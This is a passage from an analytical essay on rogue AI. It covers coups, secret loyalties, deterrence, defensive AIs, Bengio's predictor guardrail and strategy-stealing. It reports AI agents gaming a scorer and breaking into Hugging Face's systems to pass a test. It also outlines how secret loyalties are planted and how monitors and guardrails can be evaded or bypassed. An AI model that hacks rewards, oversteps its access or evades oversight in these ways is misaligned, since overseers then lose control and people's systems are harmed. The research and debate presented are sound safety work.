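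During the first few hours, an attack by a rogue AI would look much the same to the people in the control room as one by an AI serving a government or a wealthy owner. That is dangerous because the right response depends on who is attacking. Asking every country for help is sensible if the attacker is a rogue AI, but retaliating against an innocent country could start a war. In a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn that AI could make attribution harder, through both weapons that are difficult to trace and disinformation about who used them. By contrast, an attacker with nuclear missiles can't expect to stay anonymous, because satellites would detect the launch. If a government thinks it can pass off its attack as the work of a rogue AI, the threat of retaliation will deter it less.

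### Seizing power without other people's help

So far, anyone seizing a country has needed many other people to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners put tanks on the streets of Moscow and held the Soviet president under house arrest, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove a check on leaders, who now depend on other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak information or stall, and engineers can resign. If AI can do their jobs, a leader no longer needs their consent. A head of government might, for example, insist that the army's AI systems obey the head of government personally instead of the law. An officer who objected could then do little to stop an order by refusing to carry it out.

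It matters who has access to an AI, as well as whom it is loyal to. Suppose an AI company has a model far better than anyone else's at planning, designing weapons and breaking into networks. A few executives or officials who controlled it could use the equivalent of a huge expert workforce to try to seize power, while everyone who might oppose them had only older models. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want several independent bodies to have access to the strongest systems.

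The argument depends on how much of the work AI can take over. Software can't yet patrol a street, and armies still consist mostly of people, so a sudden military coup by machines would need far more robots and autonomous weapons than any country has. A leader who gradually weakens courts and elections needs clerks, analysts and censors more than infantry, and AI could replace many of them sooner than it could replace soldiers. Judges and voters could still reject the result.

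### Secret loyalties

An AI has a secret loyalty when it appears to serve its operators but works for someone else. Someone with access to training could create one by rewarding the model for favouring a particular person in rare situations and for behaving normally the rest of the time. Testers who didn't know about those situations might find nothing odd. If the company then used the model to help train its successors, the model could pass the loyalty on, much as Cotra imagines a hidden group of rogue agents recruiting each new model.

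Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry especially about secretly loyal models in armed forces. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene, so a conspirator might need only a small share of a country's military AI to be loyal to them.

If the developer's chief executive planted the secret loyalty, the system is obeying a human master, and if an engineer planted it without the company's permission, the engineer has hijacked the system. In either case, the system would look rogue to the army that bought it. The distinction helps investigators because a secret loyalty has a beneficiary, who may have accomplices and a bank account, and who can confess. Investigators of a rogue AI have no such leads, but their technical search is much the same, because they too must find behaviour that the system is concealing.

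### Can anyone deter or bargain with a rogue AI?

Generous and colleagues think deterrence may not work on a rogue AI. Deterrence requires an adversary that perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment, and they consider a highly capable, self-preserving AI unlikely to do this. They argue that sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might lose their effect once the AI could copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy.

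Part of this seems too strong, because an AI that plans can weigh costs, and one that tries to keep running has something to lose. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went to great lengths to avoid a penalty from a scorer that wasn't there. Two other obstacles to deterrence are more serious. First, threatening to delete a copy has little effect if there are backups that nobody can find. Second, deterrence needs a believable promise to leave the AI alone if it behaves. Most operators would delete a rogue AI as soon as they found it, however well it had behaved since escaping, so it would gain nothing by holding back. Rendall and colleagues describe how this could escalate if people fear that an AI will gain an advantage over them and the AI expects them to shut it down. Both then have a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

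Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, is more optimistic about incentives. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a hypothetical superintelligence that doesn't care about human welfare and needs zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, and the superintelligence can either buy it or steal it.

If people can punish theft, for instance by capping the AI's electricity, the AI will prefer to buy rather than steal. But the threat is credible only if people would lose less by carrying it out than by tolerating the theft, so small thefts may go unpunished.

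Thompson then considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has rivals. If people can move their zinc production to another AI's territory, the local AI has a reason to take less.

Next, Thompson takes the rivals away. The AI's choice now depends on its patience. Suppose it can take 100 units this year by seizing everything, after which people produce so little that it gets only 10 a year. Alternatively, it can "tax" them 30 units a year for ever. If δ is the value it puts on a unit next year relative to a unit now, taxing is at least as good when

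30 / (1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 10δ / (1 − δ).

This simplifies to 90δ ≥ 70, or δ of at least about 0.78. Thompson expects a machine with backups and no natural lifespan to be more patient than that, and so to rule as a "rational autocrat". Training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could therefore make a powerful one more destructive.

In the hardest case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing, and offering to produce more if the AI pays in advance. If trade is worth 50 units to the AI and ignoring people is worth 30, it will pay as long as it values later delivery at least 60% as much as immediate delivery. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once: no credible punishment, nowhere to flee and an impatient AI.

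These results hold only while the AI gets more from living, working people than it could get from their resources without them. In the tax example, if the AI seizes everything and then runs the mines itself with robots, its income in later years is no longer 10.

| What the AI gets each year after seizing everything | Patience (δ) at which taxing people becomes the better choice |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 |
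| 20 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 30 or more | None is enough |

Thompson argues that a superintelligence would still leave simple production to people so it could spend its time on harder problems. This is the standard economic argument from comparative advantage, but it assumes that keeping people takes few resources. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, yet farmers kept far fewer of them because horses need feed and pasture. People also need land and energy, which a superintelligence might use in other ways.

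Thompson suggests bribing an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them, for example through pollution, and says that people will try harder to find a way to pay when the harm is larger. But it is hard to see what they could offer.

Rogue AIs at present would depend on people for almost everything, which gives people leverage over them. The difficulty is finding the AIs and making promises they have reason to believe. Several copies of an AI make this harder, since an agreement with one may not bind the others. A government ministry is easier to negotiate with because people know where to find it, and it has a chain of command and a reputation to protect for future negotiations.

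### Which would be worse?

Tom Davidson, who wrote about coups with two others, leans towards thinking that a takeover by a person would be worse than one by AI. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) sets out the reasons and describes itself as a rough research note.

Davidson expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does, for two reasons. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty in people, whereas developers try to reward AIs only for good conduct. Developers can also watch AIs much more closely than a society watches its members.

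But average AIs and average people don't seize power. Davidson illustrates the problem with a graph, and a small calculation can make it more precise. Suppose moral quality follows a bell curve, with people averaging 0 and AIs averaging 1. The standard deviation is 1 for people and 3 for AIs, since nobody knows much about what future systems will value. If only those scoring below −2 try to take over, about 2% of people and 16% of AIs will try, with average scores of about −2.4 and −3.6. With these invented numbers, the AIs that try to take over are worse than the people who do, even though AIs are better on average.

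Davidson then qualifies the graph. Whether someone seizes power may depend less on how good their goals are than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom. Developers might succeed in giving an AI kind values but fail to make it accept human control. A person who seizes a country, by contrast, is more likely than most people to be ruthless, vengeful or sadistic, traits that developers have no reason to train into an AI. Davidson also gives a good deal of weight to competence. A human ruler could make catastrophic mistakes that a superintelligence would avoid, though a ruler who took the AI's advice could avoid them too.

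The first step of the case is the weakest because it extrapolates from chatbots that developers train to be helpful and harmless. Davidson admits that later systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward productivity, and could end up filling the future with things people don't value. This caveat has looked more important since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents showed little cruelty but broke into a company's systems to pass a test.

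Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take the opposite view in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They expect that humanity could probably survive AI-assisted wars, terrorism and extreme concentrations of power, but that an AI capable of permanently disempowering everyone would plausibly cause extinction, either deliberately or as a side effect. One commenter on the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that people who had discussed the question earlier also mostly considered human takeover the lesser evil.

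The risk of extinction is the strongest reason to fear a rogue AI more than one that serves a tyrant, since a tyranny leaves survivors and the tyrant eventually dies. But a tyrant's death is less reassuring than it used to be, because AI surveillance and policing might keep the regime in place long afterward. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that this could make a totalitarian regime unshakable.

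The record so far suggests that people are more likely than AIs to try to seize power. People attempt coups fairly often, while METR knew of no comparable attempt by an AI outside artificial scenarios. This could change as AIs become more capable. The two risks also interact, because making AI reliably obedient reduces the chance that it goes rogue but makes it more useful to whoever gives the orders. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's.

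### Patrons, betrayals and refusals

A rogue AI might look for a human patron. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion by Lukas Gloor that it could send its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments that have little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. A government that accepted would solve most of the AI's practical problems by supplying chips, electricity and armed guards. It would also be able to shut the AI down, which would give the AI reason to make itself indispensable or to move copies out of the government's reach. The AI would still be rogue towards its original operator, and towards its patron as well if it deceived them, but everyone else would have to treat it as a state's weapon.

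A system that helps its owner take power might also turn on the owner. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotter has to trust AI to carry out the seizure and can't easily have people check on it, because the plan depends on not needing them. A plotter who understood this might hesitate, but people who attempt coups are not usually cautious.

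In the remaining mixed case, the AI refuses to help its owner seize power because the developer trained it to refuse. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, quotes Anthropic's explicit rule that Claude must not "assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways". The rule applies "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

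OpenAI puts more emphasis on who may give instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes benefiting humanity as the company's own aim, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command consisting of the Model Spec (its published rules for its models) and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. It argues that if a company trained models to choose whom to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

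OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use good judgement "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". The revision lists human agency among its five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, and developers and users direct the models within them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

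The two approaches may give the same answer when a customer asks for help with a coup, since either company can forbid it. They differ more when the plotters run the AI company. Anthropic's rule explicitly covers that case, whereas OpenAI's chain of command includes OpenAI itself. However, an instruction from OpenAI that contradicted the published Spec might not count as "applicable."

Neither document can guarantee how a model will behave. Anthropic says that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. A company's leaders could also train another version without the rule, as could a government that took the weights. The rule would still force them to take that extra step, which other people might notice. The rule also has a drawback, because the model has to judge which uses of power are legitimate, and someone might persuade it that an ordinary election or a lawful arrest is illegitimate.

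### Containing an AI that has a state behind it

Defenders can delete a rogue AI from a hijacked server with the owner's permission, but breaking into a ministry's data centre to delete its AI is an attack on that country and risks a war. The ministry may also have defensive AIs guarding its system. Other states can still use defensive AIs to protect their own networks. Containing a powerful state's AI therefore has to mean something similar to Cold War "containment", which meant limiting the Soviet Union's expansion without trying to destroy it.

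When an AI serves a government, outsiders can still deter the government, even if they can't deter the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as physical strikes on data centres. They think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep deterrence stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, give outsiders some view of their data centres and build them far from cities. The threat of sabotage would also give governments a reason to avoid losing control of an AI by accident.

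Rendall and colleagues doubt that a threat to attack a rival's AI project is believable. Cyberattacks might not stop the project. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war over something the other could present as harmless research. They might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. Generous and colleagues add that nobody knows where states would draw their red lines on AI, or whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets in wartime.

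Scher and colleagues would rather have states agree to limits before anyone builds a superintelligence. Their draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. It also bans concentrations of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Members would sanction countries that refused to join and, if necessary, disrupt their AI projects. Much of that pressure would come from the United States and China, so the agreement would offer far less protection if either government were behind the harmful AI.

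## What is the case for using AIs to contain a rogue AI?

Sam Altman and Elon Musk argued for using AIs against other AIs when they announced OpenAI in December 2015. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that planned to share its research, and the journalist Steven Levy asked them whether sharing it might help people with bad intentions. Altman answered that most humans are good and can together contain the occasional Dr. Evil, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. Musk thought the best protection was for as many people as possible to have AI, so that nobody had a monopoly on its powers.

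This was an argument for giving AI away, and it did not explain how the good AIs would stop a bad one. The blogger Scott Alexander disputed it within days, but other writers have since worked out parts of the idea in more detail.

### From guardians to defensive technology

Amitai and Oren Etzioni (2016), in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, called for "AI Guardians", programs that check whether other AIs have strayed from their programmers' guidelines and correct them if they have. They compared guardians with the supervisors and accountants who check people's work. They thought humans couldn't do all of this checking for AI, because some systems keep learning after release and nobody can follow the changes as they happen. For example, a self-driving car might learn to speed by imitating the cars around it, so they wanted another program to monitor it as it drives.

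Oren Etzioni gave another example in Boing Boing's *Artificial intelligence won't destroy the human race anytime soon* (2016). A bank's loan program may discriminate by race without using race as a variable, because postcodes and other details can stand in for it. A person would find this very hard to detect among so many variables, so Etzioni wanted another AI to analyse the program's behaviour.

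The Etzionis argued that a guardian doesn't need to be smarter than the system it watches, since a household circuit breaker is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects. The comparison is more encouraging for a car that gradually learns to drive badly than for an agent like OpenAI's, which spent days trying to fool a scorer, because a circuit breaker doesn't have to stop something that is trying to get around it.

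*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) made the case for defence on a much larger scale. Drexler expected very capable AI to arrive as many services, each with a bounded task, instead of as one machine that could do everything. The rest of the world's AI would then be more capable than any single system. Drexler distinguished a "supercapability", which is enormous by present standards, from a "superpower", which an AI has only if it outclasses everyone else combined. An AI that could break into any computer of 2019 would have a supercapability, but it would gain little if other AIs had already secured the computers it wanted to attack.

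To reach that position, Drexler wants AIs to compete at inventing attacks and defences before a dangerous agent exists, in simulations that make generous assumptions about the attacker's methods but give the defender far more resources. Society would install the defences that withstood the attacks, and would watch physical equipment closely enough to know what an untrustworthy party could do with it. The plan needs surveillance that rival governments would accept, but it doesn't require putting an AI with human values in charge of the world, which Drexler thinks would provoke powerful opponents to strike first. He admits that he raises more questions than he can explore. Agents that can carry out a large intrusion have also arrived before the defences did, and Drexler has since conceded that language models may make general agents easier to build than he expected in the report.

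Yann LeCun first made his version of the argument partly as a joke, in the 2016 post that Muehlhauser answered. He suggested building a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy a malevolent general one. He wrote that the narrow AI would win if the two had equal computing power, because the general AI would have to spend some of its resources on taking over the world.

In January 2024 LeCun made a similar point seriously, telling TIME that society should develop AI openly and quickly so that the "good guys" stay ahead: "And then it's my good AI against your bad AI." If someone built a badly behaved AI, smarter good ones would take it down, as police and armies do with people. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that plenty of Americans own powerful weapons anyway, and that he considered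 those weapons a much bigger danger than AI. This is an odd defence of the comparison, since it concedes that the police fail to prevent much of the harm.

LeCun has not changed his mind since the Hugging Face attack. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he says that such incidents are "totally preventable" and that the agents' sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". Altman has become more concerned. The Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) lists him among the executives whose warnings about uncontrollable AI led to calls for slower development. LeCun rejected those calls at an event in Seoul, saying that AI will improve gradually in many fields and that no system will suddenly appear with the power to rule humanity.

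His other views imply that most of the AIs that could reliably police rogue ones have not been built yet. In the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, while he still worked at Meta, he called language models "intrinsically unsafe" because developers can control them only through training, and a prompt unlike anything in that training can undo that control. He expects a different kind of AI, with guardrails that no prompt can remove, to replace them within a few years.

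Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes an approach that depends less on the character of AIs. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* argued for speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as secure software and protection against pandemics. Good defences work whether the attacker is a person, a government's AI or a rogue one. In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin also discussed a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency, so he evidently did not count on defensive technology being ready in time.

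### The argument in four premises

These writers draw on a common stock of claims:

1. Most AIs will behave well.
2. The well-behaved AIs will command more computing power, money and access than a rogue one.
3. They can respond at machine speed.
4. They can notice things in code, logs and messages that people would miss.

If all four are true, defensive AIs should usually be able to stop a rogue AI before it does irreversible damage. But few of the writers make arguments that depend on all four.

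| | Most AIs behave well | More resources than the rogue | Machine speed | Noticing what people miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Musk, 2015 | Essential | Essential | Helpful | Helpful |
| The Etzionis | Only the guardians have to | Not needed | Essential | Essential |
| Drexler | Not needed if the services do their narrow jobs | Essential | Helpful | Essential |
| LeCun | Essential | Essential, along with greater intelligence | Helpful | Helpful |
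| Buterin | Not needed | Less important if defence is cheap | Helpful | Helpful |

The claims about speed and perception already have good support. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in about the time between one workday and the next, and METR's investigators needed AI assistants to get through the transcripts.

The claims about good behaviour and resources are forecasts. Most of the agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack, so an AI placed among misbehaving ones may not side with people. The strategy-stealing assumption, a stricter version of the claim about resources, is that people with aligned AI can match any strategy for gaining influence that a misaligned AI with similar resources could use.

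### Five kinds of defensive AI

"Good AI" covers systems with very different jobs, and some of them need much more power than others.

| Defensive AI | What it watches | Power it needs | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor inside a company | The commands and written reasoning of the company's agents | Access to logs, and a way to pause a run | A rogue deployment before it spreads |
| AI that finds and repairs security flaws | Software | Access to the code, and people or programs that install the repairs | Break-ins, whoever attempts them |
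| Protective assistant | The messages and payments of a person or institution | Access to private data, and the ability to hold a payment | Fraud, and attempts to deceive or recruit people |
| Non-agentic predictor | Actions that another AI proposes | A veto | Dangerous actions by any agent connected to it |
| Hunter | Outside networks and machines | The ability to enter or disable other people's computers | Copies that have already spread |

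A monitor has the best chance of acting early, because the agent it watches is still on its operator's machines. But it is useful only if somebody responds, and OpenAI's staff let the run continue after an early alarm. Letting the monitor pause agents by itself would remove that delay, but it would also stop some harmless runs. The Etzionis mention the same trade-off in cars, where drivers complain that automatic emergency brakes stop the car for no reason.

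An AI can repair software without deciding whether anyone is rogue. Drexler points out that some operating systems already have mathematical proofs of security, and cites seL4, a small program at the core of such systems. Such proofs cover only the properties someone chose to prove. They don't protect a company whose passwords are exposed on the web, as some of Hugging Face's were.

Protective assistants would help people detect deception by a rogue AI. If a rogue AI posed as a supplier to get money, for example, an assistant could check whether the request was genuine. LeCun told TIME that AI assistants will eventually mediate everyone's "entire information diet". They would then be very well placed to filter out deception, but a compromised assistant would be very dangerous to its owner. The Etzionis proposed a related program, the "ethics bot", which would learn a person's values partly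 from data on their computers and would answer to that person, not the manufacturer.

Hunters are the only kind on the list designed to remove a rogue AI from machines that its operator doesn't control. LeCun's narrow AI of 2016 was a hunter. A hunter needs many of the abilities that make a rogue AI dangerous, including breaking into computers, so its loyalty matters more than a monitor's.

### A predictor with no goal

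Yoshua Bengio wants to use a non-agentic AI as the guard. He launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, to build this system, which he calls Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which introduced the design, also proposes using Scientist AI as a research tool for building smarter AIs safely, a task the paper describes as particularly dangerous to give to agents.

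Bengio's essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes agents that had coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces this sort of behaviour to training. A language model learns to imitate people, who have drives such as self-preservation, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for the effects of its outputs. Older proposals for a harmless "oracle" would have locked a finished superintelligence in a box and asked it questions. Bengio and colleagues instead want to train the system in the box, so that it is unlikely to develop preferences.

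Predicting an outcome is different from pursuing it. A forecaster who estimates a 30% chance of flooding may have no stake in whether it floods. But if the town pays the forecaster for every family that evacuates, the forecaster has a reason to say 60%. Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, is supposed to have no stake in what it predicts, like the forecaster before the town's offer. It can predict what a scheming agent would do without scheming itself.

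The Predictor's training data would separate the fact that someone wrote a statement from the question of whether it is true. An ordinary language model that reads "I must not let them switch me off" learns to produce similar sentences. For the Predictor, engineers would convert that sentence into a record that a certain author wrote it at a certain time. They would reserve plain statements of fact for things like direct measurements and proofs. The Predictor would then learn to estimate how probable a statement is, given all the evidence in the data. For difficult questions, another component would propose intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor would judge those as well.

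The other feature is that training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. This rules out the kind of reinforcement learning that taught OpenAI's agents to produce whatever a scorer would rate highly. Engineers are not even allowed to choose between two saved versions of the Predictor by how accurate each was in use, because a version could score well by nudging the world towards its own predictions. They can still record what happened and include it in the training data for a later Predictor.

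Bengio and colleagues call the resulting system honest, by which they mean calibrated and non-strategic. An honest Predictor can still be wrong.

### How the veto would work

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. Before the patch is installed, the surrounding software queries the Predictor for the likely benefits and harms and how uncertain they are, then compares the answers with limits people set in advance.

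Bengio and colleagues define the limit by comparing the action with doing nothing. If p is the probability of harm, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). The guardrail subtracts the log-odds of harm without the action from the log-odds of harm with it, and blocks the action if the difference exceeds a threshold, α. With an invented threshold of 1, which lets the odds of harm rise about 2.7-fold, it would treat four proposed patches like this:

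| Chance of harm without the patch | Chance of harm with the patch | Difference in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | +0.69 | Allow |
| 0.1% | 1% | +2.31 | Block |
| 5% | 2% | −0.95 | Allow |
| 20% | 40% | +0.98 | Allow |

The comparison is useful because a simple rule against any action with more than a 1% chance of harm would block the third patch, even though that patch makes the system safer. However, the guardrail also allows the patch in the last row, which doubles an already high risk. Engineers would want a much lower threshold for severe harms, or a second limit on the total risk.

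When the guardrail blocks something, the system falls back on a safe default, such as leaving the old software in place.

### Could training produce a deceptive predictor anyway?

A Predictor that underestimated harm at the right moments would be worse than none, because people would trust it. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is improbable. They consider harms that need a series of well-coordinated mistakes, each consistent with the others, or a few extremely large ones. Very few of the possible Predictors would make such mistakes by chance, and nothing in the training rewards the ones that do. They prove that

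probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group with similar training scores, and C is the largest factor by which training could accidentally multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. If C were 100 million instead, the limit would be 10%, which is too high to be reassuring. The proof assumes a limit on C. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to think both numbers are small, but the theorem doesn't determine their values.

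The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so it may not cover a plan that needs the Predictor to miss only one warning. It doesn't cover questions worded to mislead the Predictor either. A rogue agent would have good reason to word questions that way, much as OpenAI's agents disguised submissions to Hugging Face. A guardrail that relies on the agent's own description of its action could be honest and still approve the wrong action.

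As of July 2026, the design was still partly a specification. Bengio and colleagues state what converting raw text into labelled records must achieve, for instance, but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. They also leave some assumptions for experiments to check, such as that the Predictor can separate truth from hearsay in informal subjects.

### What use is a guard that cannot act?

A predictor can't shut down a server, repair a flaw or chase an escaped copy. If rogue agents act within hours, people who rely on a predictor that only answers questions may still lose to them.

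Bengio and colleagues reply that engineers can put whatever agency the system needs into ordinary program code, which people can read and audit, and have the Predictor check each step. Such a program might list 50 possible repairs to a server, use the Predictor to find the one most likely to close the security hole and estimate the harm it could do, and install it if that estimate is below the limit. Companies could also keep their existing agents and put the Predictor between those agents and the outside world.

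This answers the complaint about usefulness, but part of the safety argument no longer applies. The 2026 proof covers a single Predictor, but not several interacting Predictors or agents that engineers build on top of one. A program that calls a predictor thousands of times to pursue a goal may behave much like the agents it was meant to replace. The veto also works only on actions that pass through it. An operator can route its own agents' commands through a Predictor, but an agent already running on a hijacked server can skip the check.

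## Would a majority of well-behaved AIs be enough?

Sam Altman's claim that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor relies on good AIs outnumbering bad ones. In *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, Jessica Taylor proves something close to this for a simplified game in which players divide a fixed prize. Each player chooses an action, and the rules determine each player's share from everyone's actions and some fact about the world that nobody knows. The rules treat all players alike.

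Suppose one of 100 players is a rogue AI and the other 99 are well-behaved. If all 99 copy the rogue's strategy, all 100 are doing the same thing, so each can expect 1% of the prize. Together, the well-behaved players can expect 99%, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. They don't need to understand the world better than the rogue does, or even coordinate with one another.

A coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is any whole number above 1, can secure at least that share of the prize on average. Narrow majorities get a weaker guarantee. One reader pointed out that in some games a coalition with just under two-thirds of the players can't get more than half the prize. In other games a majority can get far more than its proportional share. For example, if everyone who picks the most popular of 1,000 options shares the prize, a majority can agree on a randomly chosen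 option, which an outsider has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing.

The proof requires the majority to know the minority's strategy. Taylor adds that copying a strategy is hard to define outside a game, because the best way to gain resources depends on one's circumstances. For example, a hospital's AI can't literally copy a rogue AI that is hiding on hijacked servers.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

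In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers whether the real world is similar enough to Taylor's game. He imagines that misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. People might then hope to keep at least 99% of the influence over the long-term future.

That hope depends on the "strategy-stealing" assumption that people with similar resources could match whatever the misaligned AI did to gain influence. Christiano specifies "flexible" influence, meaning influence that people can decide how to use later, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. For instance, if a rogue AI makes money by trading shares, an aligned AI can trade shares too and pay the profits into its owner's account.

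The name comes from game theory and doesn't imply spying. Christiano explains that the aligned AI would use whatever method of planning the misaligned AI used to find its strategy. This avoids Taylor's problem of having to know what the other side is doing, but it requires the aligned AI to be about as good at planning as the misaligned one.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and considers alignment the most important. If developers can build very capable AIs but can't align them, people have nothing comparable to use against a rogue. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented that people would probably keep their 99% if they had solved alignment and weren't fighting one another, but he was less sure how they would get into that position. He usually worries about scenarios in which developers fail to solve alignment and release the systems anyway, leaving misaligned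 AIs with most of the resources. The 99% figure makes more sense if alignment mostly works but fails in a few dangerous systems.

Human bodies are another weakness. A rogue AI could threaten to release a plague that wouldn't harm it, and people can't make the same threat in return. Christiano notes that machines are vulnerable too, since they rely on complex infrastructure. At present that vulnerability is severe, because a rogue AI needs people to keep the electricity on. People can also be persuaded, so if an AI does whatever its owner wants, an attacker can redirect it by changing the owner's mind.

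Threats can work even for a very small minority. In Christiano's example, the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The 99% can't copy this, because they would be threatening to destroy what they want to keep. Christiano is unsure how serious this problem is. An AI that doesn't care whether the world survives could also gain by taking profitable risks that others avoid. He worries less about this, because causing human extinction on purpose seems much easier than causing it by accident. But Wei Dai, a computer engineer who debated the essay with him, pointed out that some people want to kill everyone, for example to end suffering, and could build AIs with that goal. Christiano agreed that such people have an advantage.

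AIs may also find it easier to work together than people do. Several AIs with simple, explicit goals might agree on a precise compromise and act as a bloc while people are still arguing about who should control what they jointly own. Christiano thinks people could manage well enough by dividing the gains or holding a lottery for control of them.

### How quickly could 1% become half?

People spend most of what they have on food, housing, health and enjoyment, but a rogue AI might spend everything on gaining influence. Suppose the AI has 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on influence, while people spend a tenth of their 99%. The AI then accounts for 1 / (1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of total spending on influence. Christiano treats this as a one-time advantage, which a majority could partly reverse, for example by taxing savings.

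A higher growth rate is more dangerous because its effect compounds. If a rogue AI's resources grow 30% a year and everyone else's grow 20%, the ratio of its resources to theirs increases by a factor of 1.3 / 1.2 each year. If it starts with 1% of the total, it catches up with everyone else combined after ln 99 / ln(1.3 / 1.2), or about 57 years. If its resources instead double every year, it catches up in about nine.

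| Rogue's share at the start | Years to parity, growing 30% a year against 20% | Years to parity, growing 100% a year against 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 29 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 57 | 9 |
| 0.01% | 115 | 18 |
| One-millionth | 173 | 27 |

Making the rogue's starting share a hundred times smaller only doubles the time, from 57 to 115 years. So the growth rates matter much more than the size of the original majority, as long as the rogue can keep growing faster.

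A rogue AI that accounted for one percent of the world's annual output probably couldn't go unnoticed. That share is more than a trillion dollars, and the AI would have suppliers, customers and electricity bills that investigators could trace. The calculation also assumes that nobody interferes for decades.

### Copying a rogue or stopping it

Christiano concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to reason with, as long as people also look at how it could fail. The essay's page includes a poll on whether the approximation is good enough to act on. Of the 23 readers who gave a probability, only four went above 50%, and the median was 28%. These were forum users who chose to answer, so the poll is weak evidence of expert opinion in general.

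Dai's main objection is that an AI may not be able to be both easy to control and good at long-term competition. He compares this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. A person can see that the opponent is getting better positions and still have no idea what to do about it. The only remedy is to let another AI choose every move, because the person will lose if they insist on understanding each one.

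Christiano replies that the owner can ask the AI to gain resources while leaving the owner in control of them. The AI can work out how, so the owner doesn't have to approve individual moves. Dai doubts that this solves the problem, because an owner who doesn't understand which resources matter can't easily check whether they are still in control. Christiano's answer seems adequate for familiar resources that an owner can count, such as money, but less so for a contest over something that people don't yet know is valuable.

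Dai also suggests that a rogue could deliberately choose methods that decent people would refuse to copy. Christiano wasn't sure this was possible. Ordinary crime seems like a fairly good example, since a company that loses customers to a fraudster can't respond by committing fraud.

But defenders don't have to gain influence as fast as a rogue AI if they can find it and switch it off, just as the police don't have to earn as much as burglars to stop them. Christiano writes near the end of his essay that "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad", which may be its most important sentence for containment. Whether defenders can do this depends on how hard it is to defend against an attack.

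### Does more spending on both sides favour the defender?

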